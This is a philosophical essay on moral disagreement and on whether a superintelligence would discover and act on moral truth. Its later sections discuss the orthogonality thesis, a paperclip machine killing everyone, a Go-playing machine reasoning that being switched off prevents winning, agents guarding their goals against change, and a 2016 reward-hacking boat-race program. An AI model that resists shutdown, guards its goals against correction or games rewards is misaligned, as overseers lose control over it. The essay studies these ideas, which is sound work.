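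John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich suggest another case. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a man with a reputation for revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. Neither group seems to have missed a fact. But most people in both groups have probably not examined their views about honour systematically, so we don't know whether the difference would persist if they did.

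Philosophers who study population ethics have examined their views and still disagree about whether it is better to add happy lives or to raise average well-being. Suppose we must choose between a future in which a million people each have a well-being of 100 and one in which three million each have 50, a level at which life is still good. The larger population has more total well-being, 150 million against 100 million, but a lower average.

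In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that we run into trouble whether we judge a population by its total wellbeing or by its average. If only the total matters, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a million flourishing people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the average matters, we could improve a world where everyone is in agony by adding people whose agony is slightly milder. Gustaf Arrhenius has since drawn up short lists of conditions that most people find compelling, and proved that no theory can meet every condition on any one list. An intelligent person can follow his proofs, but they do not show which condition to give up.

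Ignorance and self-interest explain little of this dispute. A realist may reply that the subject is young, or that this question has no definite answer although other moral questions do. According to Tersman, critics of the second reply ask why, if there is no answer, such competent people have not noticed and stopped taking sides. Horn thinks several popular arguments that use disagreement against moral realism fail, but that a fundamental kind of disagreement would leave us without justified beliefs about objective moral facts. Population ethics supports the narrower conclusion that we have reason to doubt that reasoning can settle every moral question. It does not give us reason to doubt that reasoning can settle some, since nearly everyone who works in the field agrees that agony is bad.

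### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who have the same priors and revise them by Bayes' theorem cannot disagree if their opinions are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient has an infection. Each runs a separate test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Anna's test is positive, so she raises her probability to 80 per cent. Ben's is negative, so he lowers his to 20. When they share these figures, each can work out the other's result. The results cancel out, so both doctors return to 50 per cent. Econlib (2015) quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

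If Ben had started at 10 per cent, he would return to 10 per cent and Anna to 50, so they would still disagree after sharing all their evidence, as Swinburne and Draper do about God. The same may be true of Ruth and Martin, who differ over how strongly the facts they share support the claim that the doctor may act. If non-cognitivists are right that Ruth and Martin disagree in attitude, the two may have no probabilities to compare.

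Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that even shared priors do not guarantee agreement. Aumann's proof also requires, for example, that it is common knowledge which priors the two people share and that each revises them correctly. Lederman shows that if we relax these requirements slightly, rational people can knowingly disagree. This fits real disputes, in which scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors who have debated a verdict at length, often know exactly what the others think and still disagree without seeming irrational.

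### Whether evidence permits only one conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that fully rational people with the same evidence can't disagree. Permissivists reject it because reasonable people may weigh the same considerations differently. William James observed that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and someone who minds errors more will wait longer before she believes anything.

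Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, tests permissivism with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One theory of his illness is simpler, and the other fits the data a little better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity, so she gives the simpler theory a probability of 65 per cent, while her colleague gives it 35. If the simpler theory is true, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks she can't order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's figure equally well. If her colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as hers, she has no reason to rely on her own instead. If it is less accurate, it is hard to see why it is equally rational.

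A permissivist can answer that the doctor should judge accuracy by her own standards, which favour her own way of weighing evidence, so she need not admit that her colleague is as likely to be right as she is. But then she is close to saying that her colleague has made a mistake.

Christensen seems to have the stronger argument, but he accepts that someone who weighs evidence more rationally may be unable to prove that they do without assuming what is in dispute. There may be exactly one rational weight to give simplicity when judging whether God exists. If so, Swinburne and Draper can't both be using it, but the Uniqueness Thesis doesn't show who is wrong.

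### Disagreement between equals

If people can't prove that their own way of reasoning is better, perhaps they should move their views closer to those of people who disagree. Christensen imagines working out in his head that each of five friends owes $43 for dinner, while one of the others gets $45. When the two have disagreed before, she has been right as often as he has. He thinks he should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

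Philosophers call people in this position epistemic peers. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Suppose two friends think they are equally good at judging horse races, and they watch a long series of races without hearing the official results. If one of them could be 70 per cent confident that she was right each time they disagreed, she would eventually become almost certain that she was the better judge. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to reach that conclusion just by comparing her friend's verdicts with her own.

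Thomas Kelly replied in 2005 that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If she has judged it correctly and her friend has not, only her friend has a reason to change. Christensen answers with the case of a doctor who works out a dose, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99 per cent of people get doses wrong. She ought to have someone check the dose even if she is one of the 1 per cent who get it right, because she can't tell that she is. Disagreement with a peer is also evidence that one may have made a mistake. This answer is convincing, since the person who misjudged the evidence will think Kelly's advice allows him to keep his view too.

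However, giving peers equal weight seems to require suspending judgement on almost every controversial question. It also seems to undermine itself, since many able philosophers reject it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) responds that we should revise our views in response to disagreement on many matters, but not on how to handle disagreement.

Elga's other answer is that the people in a moral dispute may not be peers. Someone might count an adviser as a peer about arithmetic but not about euthanasia. In his main example, Ann thinks abortion is permissible and Beth does not, but they also disagree about related questions, such as whether people have souls. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, she has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion. Elga thinks that if Ann also set aside her views on all the related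 questions, she would have too little left to judge how reliable Beth is.

So Ruth may keep her view of the doctor, and Martin may keep his. But Ann marks Beth down for disagreeing with her, which is uncomfortably like what the race judge did. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* agrees with Elga that nobody can decide impartially who is a peer. If that is right, someone whose whole moral outlook is mistaken will regard everyone who could correct him as a bad judge. In Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin warns that a person who easily dismisses an equal's opinion has no reason to re-examine her own or look for better evidence.

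In 2008, Sarah McGrath defended scepticism about contested moral questions, such as the death penalty and eating meat. She argued that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. By this standard, Ruth can know that pain is bad, which almost nobody denies, but she probably does not know that the doctor may act.

### Disagreement about religion

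The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen wondered how he could keep his philosophical opinions when David Lewis rejected them despite understanding all his arguments. He was inclined to think he had some "incommunicable insight" that people who disagreed with him lacked, and he raised the same issue about religious belief. Christensen objects that disagreement alone can't show which person has the insight, and an atheist could claim to have one too.

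A believer might say instead that she has different evidence, because she has felt that God was present and the atheist has not. That is a fair reason not to treat them as peers with the same evidence. But a Hindu may have had equally vivid experiences of Krishna, and the believer needs a reason to trust her experiences more than his. If she says that sin has damaged other people's sense of God, as Plantinga does, she is relying on a doctrine that they reject, much as Ann relies on her views about souls when she judges Beth.

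The believer might also have had different beliefs if she had grown up elsewhere. Tersman describes a general argument that a belief is not knowledge if the same method could easily have produced a false one. Trusting one's parents and teachers makes some people Christians and others Muslims, so at least one group has reached false beliefs this way. But it is hard to say what counts as the same method. A woman who has compared several religions for years may have started by trusting her parents, but she no longer relies on that trust alone.

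Counting opinions will not settle the matter either, because most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists. Someone who wants to defer to the experts has to decide which group counts as the experts.

### How to check a moral judgement

Expert weather forecasters are easy to identify. Elga defers to his local forecaster, so if she says there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, he thinks so too. People who know no meteorology can check her record with a Brier score, the average squared difference between her forecasts and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 for that day if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

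In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argues that we have no comparable check on moral experts. If Martin predicts that legal euthanasia will lead families to put pressure on frail relatives, we can wait and see whether it does. But if he says that the doctor would be doing wrong, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether he was right. We could test people on uncontroversial questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, but Ruth and Martin would both pass. Cholbi argues that we need moral theory to say what a moral expert must know and when others can rely on her word. If so, people with different theories may choose different experts.

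Consistency is one possible substitute for a record, but it can only expose mistakes, since the ideally coherent Caligula would pass that test too.

Success in other fields is a poor guide to moral judgement. Philipp Lenard and Albert Einstein both won Nobel Prizes in physics, but Lenard supported Hitler and Einstein opposed him. Success is more useful when it involves predicting facts relevant to a moral question. If Martin has often predicted correctly how new laws would affect patients, Ruth has good reason to listen to him about the effects of legal euthanasia, though not about whether those effects would justify a ban.

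People sometimes judge moral thinkers by whether later generations agree with them. In about 1785, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay against punishing homosexual acts, which he did not dare to publish. Most philosophers now think he was right, and utilitarians may take this as a sign that their method works. It is about as close as moral philosophers come to a successful prediction. But we are judging Bentham by our own opinions, and most readers a century after he wrote would have judged him wrong.

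We could also ask people who have held both views. A woman who has stopped eating meat may say that she sees more clearly now, but a man who has started again may say the same. Changes of mind would be more informative if most went the same way. Suppose many people who care for the dying move from Martin's view to Ruth's, and hardly any move from hers to his. Ruth will say that experience has taught them something, and Martin may say that it has worn down their resistance to killing.

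Agreement among independent reasoners seems more promising, but it is good evidence only if we already have reason to think that the reasoners are reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has only a 40 per cent chance, it will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Human beings also share an evolutionary history, and often a culture, so their moral judgements are seldom independent.

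### Taking someone's word for it

Even if we could find someone whose moral judgement was better than our own, it would seem odd simply to accept her conclusions. Nobody is surprised when a man says he takes a pill because his doctor told him to. But if he says that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told him so, most people will think his reason is inadequate. His friend has given him a conclusion without telling him how farmers treat animals or what animals can feel.

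Non-cognitivists can explain this fairly easily, since we don't usually adopt someone else's attitudes just because she has told us about them. Realists need another explanation, because if there are moral facts, we might expect to learn them from experts as we learn other facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the man seems odd because he is deferring to a peer. It would also be strange for Christensen to abandon his answer of $43 for his friend's $45 when she is no better at arithmetic. If that is the explanation, the puzzle gives us no special reason to doubt that there are moral facts.

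Alison Hills thinks the man lacks something even if his friend is an expert. He may know that eating meat is wrong, but he doesn't understand why, so he can't explain it to others or work out whether it is also wrong to eat oysters. This seems true, and it is a good reason to ask his friend for her arguments, but not to ignore her if he can't follow them and has to decide what to do.

David Enoch argues that a person should sometimes defer to someone else's moral judgement, even without understanding the reasons for it, because he otherwise runs a greater risk of wronging someone. For example, a man might have supported several wars and later decided that each was unjust, while a friend opposed them all from the start. If they disagree about the next war, he has good reason to trust her judgement over his own. This assumes that his later opinions were better than his earlier ones, which he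 already believes. His reason might not persuade someone who still thinks the wars were just.

Moral deference also seems less odd in many religious communities. A Muslim may ask a mufti, an expert in Islamic law, whether a certain kind of loan is permissible, and accept the answer even if he can't follow the reasoning. Members of his community may see this as sensible humility, because they agree about which texts have authority and who has studied them. Ruth and Martin don't agree about these things, so neither could settle their dispute by naming an expert.

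## Whether a far more intelligent agent would find moral truth and act on it

Ruth and Martin might at least agree to consult somebody much cleverer than either of them. We can't learn much about how that would go from studies of intelligence and moral judgement, because they only compare humans with one another. Philosophers have therefore asked what a superintelligence would conclude. A superintelligence is an agent, usually imagined as a machine, that far outdoes every human at nearly every kind of thinking.

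### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could surpass every human scientist and diplomat and still use its knowledge to turn the planet and everyone on it into paperclips.

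The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if most highly intelligent agents were kind. It also has exceptions. A machine whose main goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at working out how to achieve goals, which makes his orthogonality thesis easier to defend than it may sound. The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever else full rationality requires.

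### Humean and Kantian predictions

According to Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), if Hume was right that values are independent of reason, a machine could become far more intelligent and keep whatever values its designers gave it. If Kant was right that reason itself supports some values, the designers would have less control, but the machine's values would improve as it became more rational. Designers should therefore hope that Hume was right if they trust their own values, but that Kant was right if they suspect they have made a mistake.

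A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) argues that the Humean prediction is more reasonable. It points out that a superintelligence might develop from a program for fighting wars, trading shares, proving theorems or comforting lonely people, and says it seems ridiculous to expect all of these to want the same things. But a Kantian can accept that the machines would start with different aims and still think reason could lead them all to the moral law, much as programs with very different purposes can all work out that 17 is a prime number. The post's better argument is that even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals and plans, a machine might be extremely good at getting results without being an agent of that kind.

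Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the study of AI safety, began with something like the Kantian prediction. In 1996, as a teenager, he wanted to build a superintelligence and assumed that anything so clever would know what was right far better than people do. In essays published in 2008, he described giving up this view. He had come to think of a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards certain outcomes, and he saw no reason for even a powerful one to steer towards good outcomes unless somebody had designed it to.

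### Whether it would question its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who fear a superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say it could escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability. When they say it could have any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence. But according to Müller and Cannon, an agent with general intelligence could think about ethics better than we can, so it should be able to see that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people.

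Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine built to win at the board game Go. It might realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would make it more likely to win. They ask why it should be able to think of all this but not that killing everyone would be bad, or that it is better to keep promises.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a far more intelligent machine could certainly consider whether killing is bad. Whether it would conclude that killing is bad depends on whether this is true, since a more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe falsehoods. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad unless it reduces the number of wins. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments"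 or "reduces pleasure and increases suffering", the machine can agree that killing is bad and still not care.

Few people use "bad" in the first sense. When Martin says that killing is bad, he does not mean bad for his own plans, and a superintelligence would presumably understand him. But the other senses are enough for Häggström's point. Müller and Cannon's argument requires "bad" to refer to something that gives the machine a reason regardless of what it wants. Häggström accepts that this would change matters if such a thing existed, so the dispute depends on moral realism as much as on intelligence.

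Like Dung, Häggström thinks that a machine able to change its goals would rarely do so, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. If the paperclip machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that can read the paperclip machine's code. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips in return. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its own goal, but only because that would lead to more paperclips.

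The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip-making machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to make paperclips. He has since admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that reasoning does not change, which his critics doubt.

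People do reconsider what they live for, which seems to give the critics some support. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe of hunger strikers, who still feel the drive but have decided that something else matters more. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from us because a separate process fixes their goals, is more plausible. Häggström thinks people may try out different goals because they can't see clearly what they want, in which case our flexibility is a sign of confusion rather than intelligence. That may be true of a student who keeps changing careers, but it is less convincing about a slave trader who came to see his trade as monstrous, unless we already agree with Häggström that there was no moral truth for him to discover.

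The argument that agents protect their goals also applies to good goals. Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" in *Against Coercion* that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse to take it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment. A superintelligence might be able to delete its concern for people as easily as we could swallow a pill. But if it really cared about them, rather than just regarding that concern as a restriction, it would have the same reason to refuse. So if Häggström is right that agents protect their goals, greater intelligence would tend to preserve whatever an agent already cared about. Aristotle held a similar view of clever people with good and bad upbringings.

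### Whether moral learning is part of general learning

An agent might not be able to become highly intelligent without learning to care about the right things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and Dung thinks this makes it natural to suppose that their intellect helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. Their intellect may have helped, but many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and colleagues, so they also had more reason than most Germans to notice what was wrong.

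In a more detailed proposal that Dung discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other. He cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems, so an intelligent but immoral machine would be much less likely. Railton does not say that such a machine is impossible, so his view is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

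Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might understand morality perfectly and still be an amoralist. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding morality is enough to make an agent act morally. It may not answer Railton, who writes about being *responsive* to what matters morally. Someone who notices that a stranger is in pain and feels no inclination to help has not responded to the pain in the ordinary sense. Perhaps children learn to understand other people partly by caring how they feel.

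Dung says that a critic of the thesis would have to show something like this, that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. The evidence about humans is mixed. The people who suffered brain damage in infancy had normal intelligence but never learned ordinary moral rules, which counts against Railton. But there are very few of them, and intelligence tests may miss the abilities he has in mind.

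Dung thinks current AI gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. Designers often train a program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. They can choose almost any reward, including a pointless one. In 2016, a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game learned to score more by circling and hitting the same targets. It became very good at this and never finished the race.

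But a video game is far less demanding than the real world. Dung leaves open whether designers could produce an agent that handles a wide range of complex tasks whatever they rewarded it for. If only some rewards would work, general intelligence would limit which goals an agent could have, though these might not be moral limits. It is also harder to say what goals a system has, or whether it has any, if its designers trained it without rewards.

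### Knowing without caring

Häggström's argument from knowledge to good conduct works only if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not think anyone can rule it out.

The condition about action is stronger than motivational internalism, which requires only *some* motivation. A machine with a slight wish to spare people and an overwhelming wish for paperclips would meet that requirement and still kill everyone. Even if morality binds every rational agent, an agent may not act on it. Sekatskaya grants that a machine might discover objective values as it would discover a theorem, but she points out that recognising a duty does not force anyone to do it. Moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. Kant would have agreed about human beings, whose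 desires compete with duty. He thought only a perfectly rational will would always do what is right, and a machine with a strong desire for paperclips would not have one.

The amoralist is a good test of these arguments, especially if we imagine him as a machine. It can say whether the doctor may end the woman's life and explain its answer better than any philosopher. Although it says that killing is wrong, it would kill Ruth, Martin and the doctor without hesitation and turn them into paperclips.

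An externalist will say that the machine knows killing is wrong but does not care, while a strong internalist will say that it has not really judged killing to be wrong. As Dung points out, the internalist has not shown that a machine that behaves this way is impossible, so it could still kill people even if internalism is true.

An internalist could reply that a machine that makes no real moral judgements must be missing some knowledge, and so is not a superintelligence, since a superintelligence would outdo us in every field. That may be correct by definition, but then we would have to find out what motivates a machine before we could call it superintelligent. The reply would matter more if the missing knowledge made the machine worse at achieving its goals. For example, someone who has never felt shame may be bad at predicting what ashamed people will do. But a machine could learn to predict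 this from how people behave, as a deaf engineer can learn which sounds other people find painful.

The amoralist counts strongly against the idea that intelligence guarantees good conduct, but does not show that knowledge never changes what an agent wants. The amoralist is also partly hypothetical. Psychopaths are the usual real examples, but if Railton is right about their cognitive deficits, they may understand morality less well than the amoralist is supposed to.

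### Moorhouse and MacAskill's dilemma

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what would happen if people had superintelligent machines as advisers. They accept that such machines could probably reason about ethics better than any human, and could clear up many factual mistakes and bad inferences. They mention Bostrom's suggestion that even our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the work. But they doubt that most people would adopt the right moral view and also act on it.

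Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful partly because they think few people want to do whatever is best. A woman who wanted that would stop helping the poor if she learned that something else was better, whereas a woman who wants to help the poor, and happens to think this is best, might not. Similarly, a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of reflection he would no longer put his partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but he will probably still buy the present.

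Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the moral truth does not depend on what people want, so it may be very far from what they want. Häggström borrows an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure were the only good, the best use of any matter would be to turn it into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor arrangement for this, so a machine that acted on the truth would have to replace them. Bostrom suggests as a compromise that it could convert almost the entire universe and leave us the Milky Way.

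Most people would not welcome advice like that. If externalism is true, they could accept that it was correct and still ignore it. If internalism is true, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity so that they won't feel they have to give.

If moral realism is false, people have no independent truth to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which in its simplest form says that an outcome is better, for me, if I prefer it. People prefer different things. A more careful subjectivist says that the better outcome is the one I would prefer after ideal reflection. Whether people converge then depends on what counts as ideal. If there is one correct way to reflect, the subjectivist has accepted the kind of objective standard he wanted to avoid. If each person may choose how to reflect, they will make different choices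 about matters such as how much simplicity counts or how far to depart from the views they started with. How often Freivogel's simulated people disagreed depended on these choices.

Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had, and which brains or machines would produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think present agreement about health and wealth is much of a guide, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

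Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that agents who kept revising their goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable sets of goals, depending on where they began, rather than all reaching the same set or changing forever. Something similar happened in Freivogel's simulations. This kind of settling would make agreement more common but not universal.

The argument against convergence under anti-realism is strong, but Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who agreed about nearly everything could still fail to achieve it. Most moral questions don't require such precise agreement. People could disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that a doctor must not kill a patient who wants to live.

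Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about realism seems weaker. A moral truth that doesn't depend on our wishes may still be close to them. If it is a moral truth that pain is bad, part of morality is already familiar, since nearly everyone wants to avoid pain. A realist who expected the truth to look completely alien would also have to explain why he trusts any of the moral judgements that made him a realist. And people sometimes act on unwelcome moral conclusions, as some students who took the class on eating meat seem to have done, though Moorhouse and MacAskill could fairly answer that most of those students went on eating meat.

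They think a good future may be possible without general agreement. If only a minority found the right moral view and wanted to act on it, they might bargain with everyone else. For example, one group could use the Milky Way to create a future most people would enjoy, while utilitarians used other galaxies as they thought best. Each group might then get most of what it wanted, although the bargain would not show which of them was right.

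### What language models show

No superintelligence exists to test, but large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, can already answer moral questions. In 2025, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto reported how 52 of these models responded to dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups of people. Among the freely available models, larger ones tended to come closer to the choices most people make. Newer versions of a model did not consistently come closer than older ones.

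In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite this study and a later one by Takemoto as evidence that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute the match largely to training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, train it to give answers that people approve of, and look for ways it still goes wrong. Myers and Everett say that a capable model without this training, or with it undone, does not match human intuitions in the same way.

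The two explanations are hard to separate because the developers with the most capable models often spend the most on such training. The best test would compare models of different sizes after identical training. Capability and training may also interact, since a more capable model could be better at learning what its raters approve of.

On either explanation, the models have learned from human judgements, so their agreement with us is not independent evidence that we are right. A model trained only on the writings of ancient slaveholders and on slaveholders' ratings of its answers would presumably defend slavery, and a larger model might defend it more skilfully.

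A model's answers about ethics also don't show how it will behave. It may answer that people should keep their agreements and then break one while carrying out a task. Tests of whether a model stays within its instructions measure conduct, so a model could fail them despite giving excellent answers about right and wrong, or pass them all without being able to give a sensible answer about ethics.

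### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but many seem inclined to reject it. In nine studies with a total of 3,895 people, Myers and Everett found that participants expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral.

In several of the studies, people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. A breakthrough, which for Tom was a pill, suddenly made the character far more intelligent. Myers and Everett wanted to know whether people expected the character only to understand morality better or also to want more strongly to act on it. They therefore asked separately about moral competence (such as knowing moral norms and predicting good and bad outcomes) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid harm). They told people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever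 those goals were.

The table shows average changes in one study of 362 people, calculated from the researchers' estimates. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

We can reasonably expect a cleverer agent to understand morality better. The increase in moral motivation is more surprising, especially because it was larger for the machine. Evolution and social life give some reason to expect intelligent humans to care about cooperating with others, but a machine need not share that history. The small increase in trust in Tom could easily be due to chance, and the evidence that people thought OmegaAI less dangerous was weak. In a later study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what the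 increase in intelligence would change. The participants expected both characters to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

These results do not show whether the orthogonality thesis is true, as Myers and Everett acknowledge. They may not even show that people reject it. Someone might assume that a company had built OmegaAI to help its customers, and that it would help them more if it became better at achieving its goals. This would be a guess about the machine's goals rather than a belief that intelligence produces good ones. The participants were also all British and thinking about imaginary cases. Still, many were apparently willing to trust a machine because it was clever, without being told what its goals were.

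### Whether a machine could become religious

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the chatbot he was testing was a person, partly because it mentioned God and called itself spiritual. Dorobantu (2024), in *Could Robots Become Religious?*, replies that we can learn little from such statements, because a chatbot can repeat what religious people have written. He asks instead what a machine would need to be sincerely religious.

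Dorobantu finds theology surprisingly open to the idea that God could want a relationship with a robot. If God loves his creatures and wants a relationship with any that are capable of it, that might include robots. The robot would have to be conscious, and intelligent enough to see things from another's point of view and to think about what is good. It might also need some limitations, such as being vulnerable and mortal.

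However, Dorobantu thinks religious robots are unlikely because of how religion developed in humans. He draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who thinks religion began with rituals such as trance-dancing. Singing and dancing together releases endorphins, the brain's natural painkillers, and helped small groups bond. Doctrines came much later, when people moved into large settlements, and never replaced the older kind of religion. A robot would not have the bodily and social needs that ritual met. It might also understand its own workings completely, and so lack the uncertainty about ourselves that Dorobantu thinks causes much human restlessness.

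Dorobantu criticises science fiction for treating religion as mainly a theory about the world. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station can't believe that creatures as inferior as human beings made it, and it comes to worship the station's energy converter. Dorobantu thinks a real robot would be unlikely to find religion this way, because people did not.

This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would join a church, but it leaves open whether the machine could find out if God exists. It could study the arguments of Swinburne and Draper without wanting to worship. It might see mistakes that both have missed, although it would still need some view about how probable God's existence was before considering the evidence. If it concluded that God exists, it might be no more moved by that conclusion than the amoralist is by morality.

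If Aquinas was right about the limits of angels' minds, a superintelligence would also have to learn about the Trinity from revelation, as a peasant does. And if Dorobantu is right that a religious creature may need to be vulnerable and limited in what it knows, the peasant might be better able than the superintelligence to respond to it.
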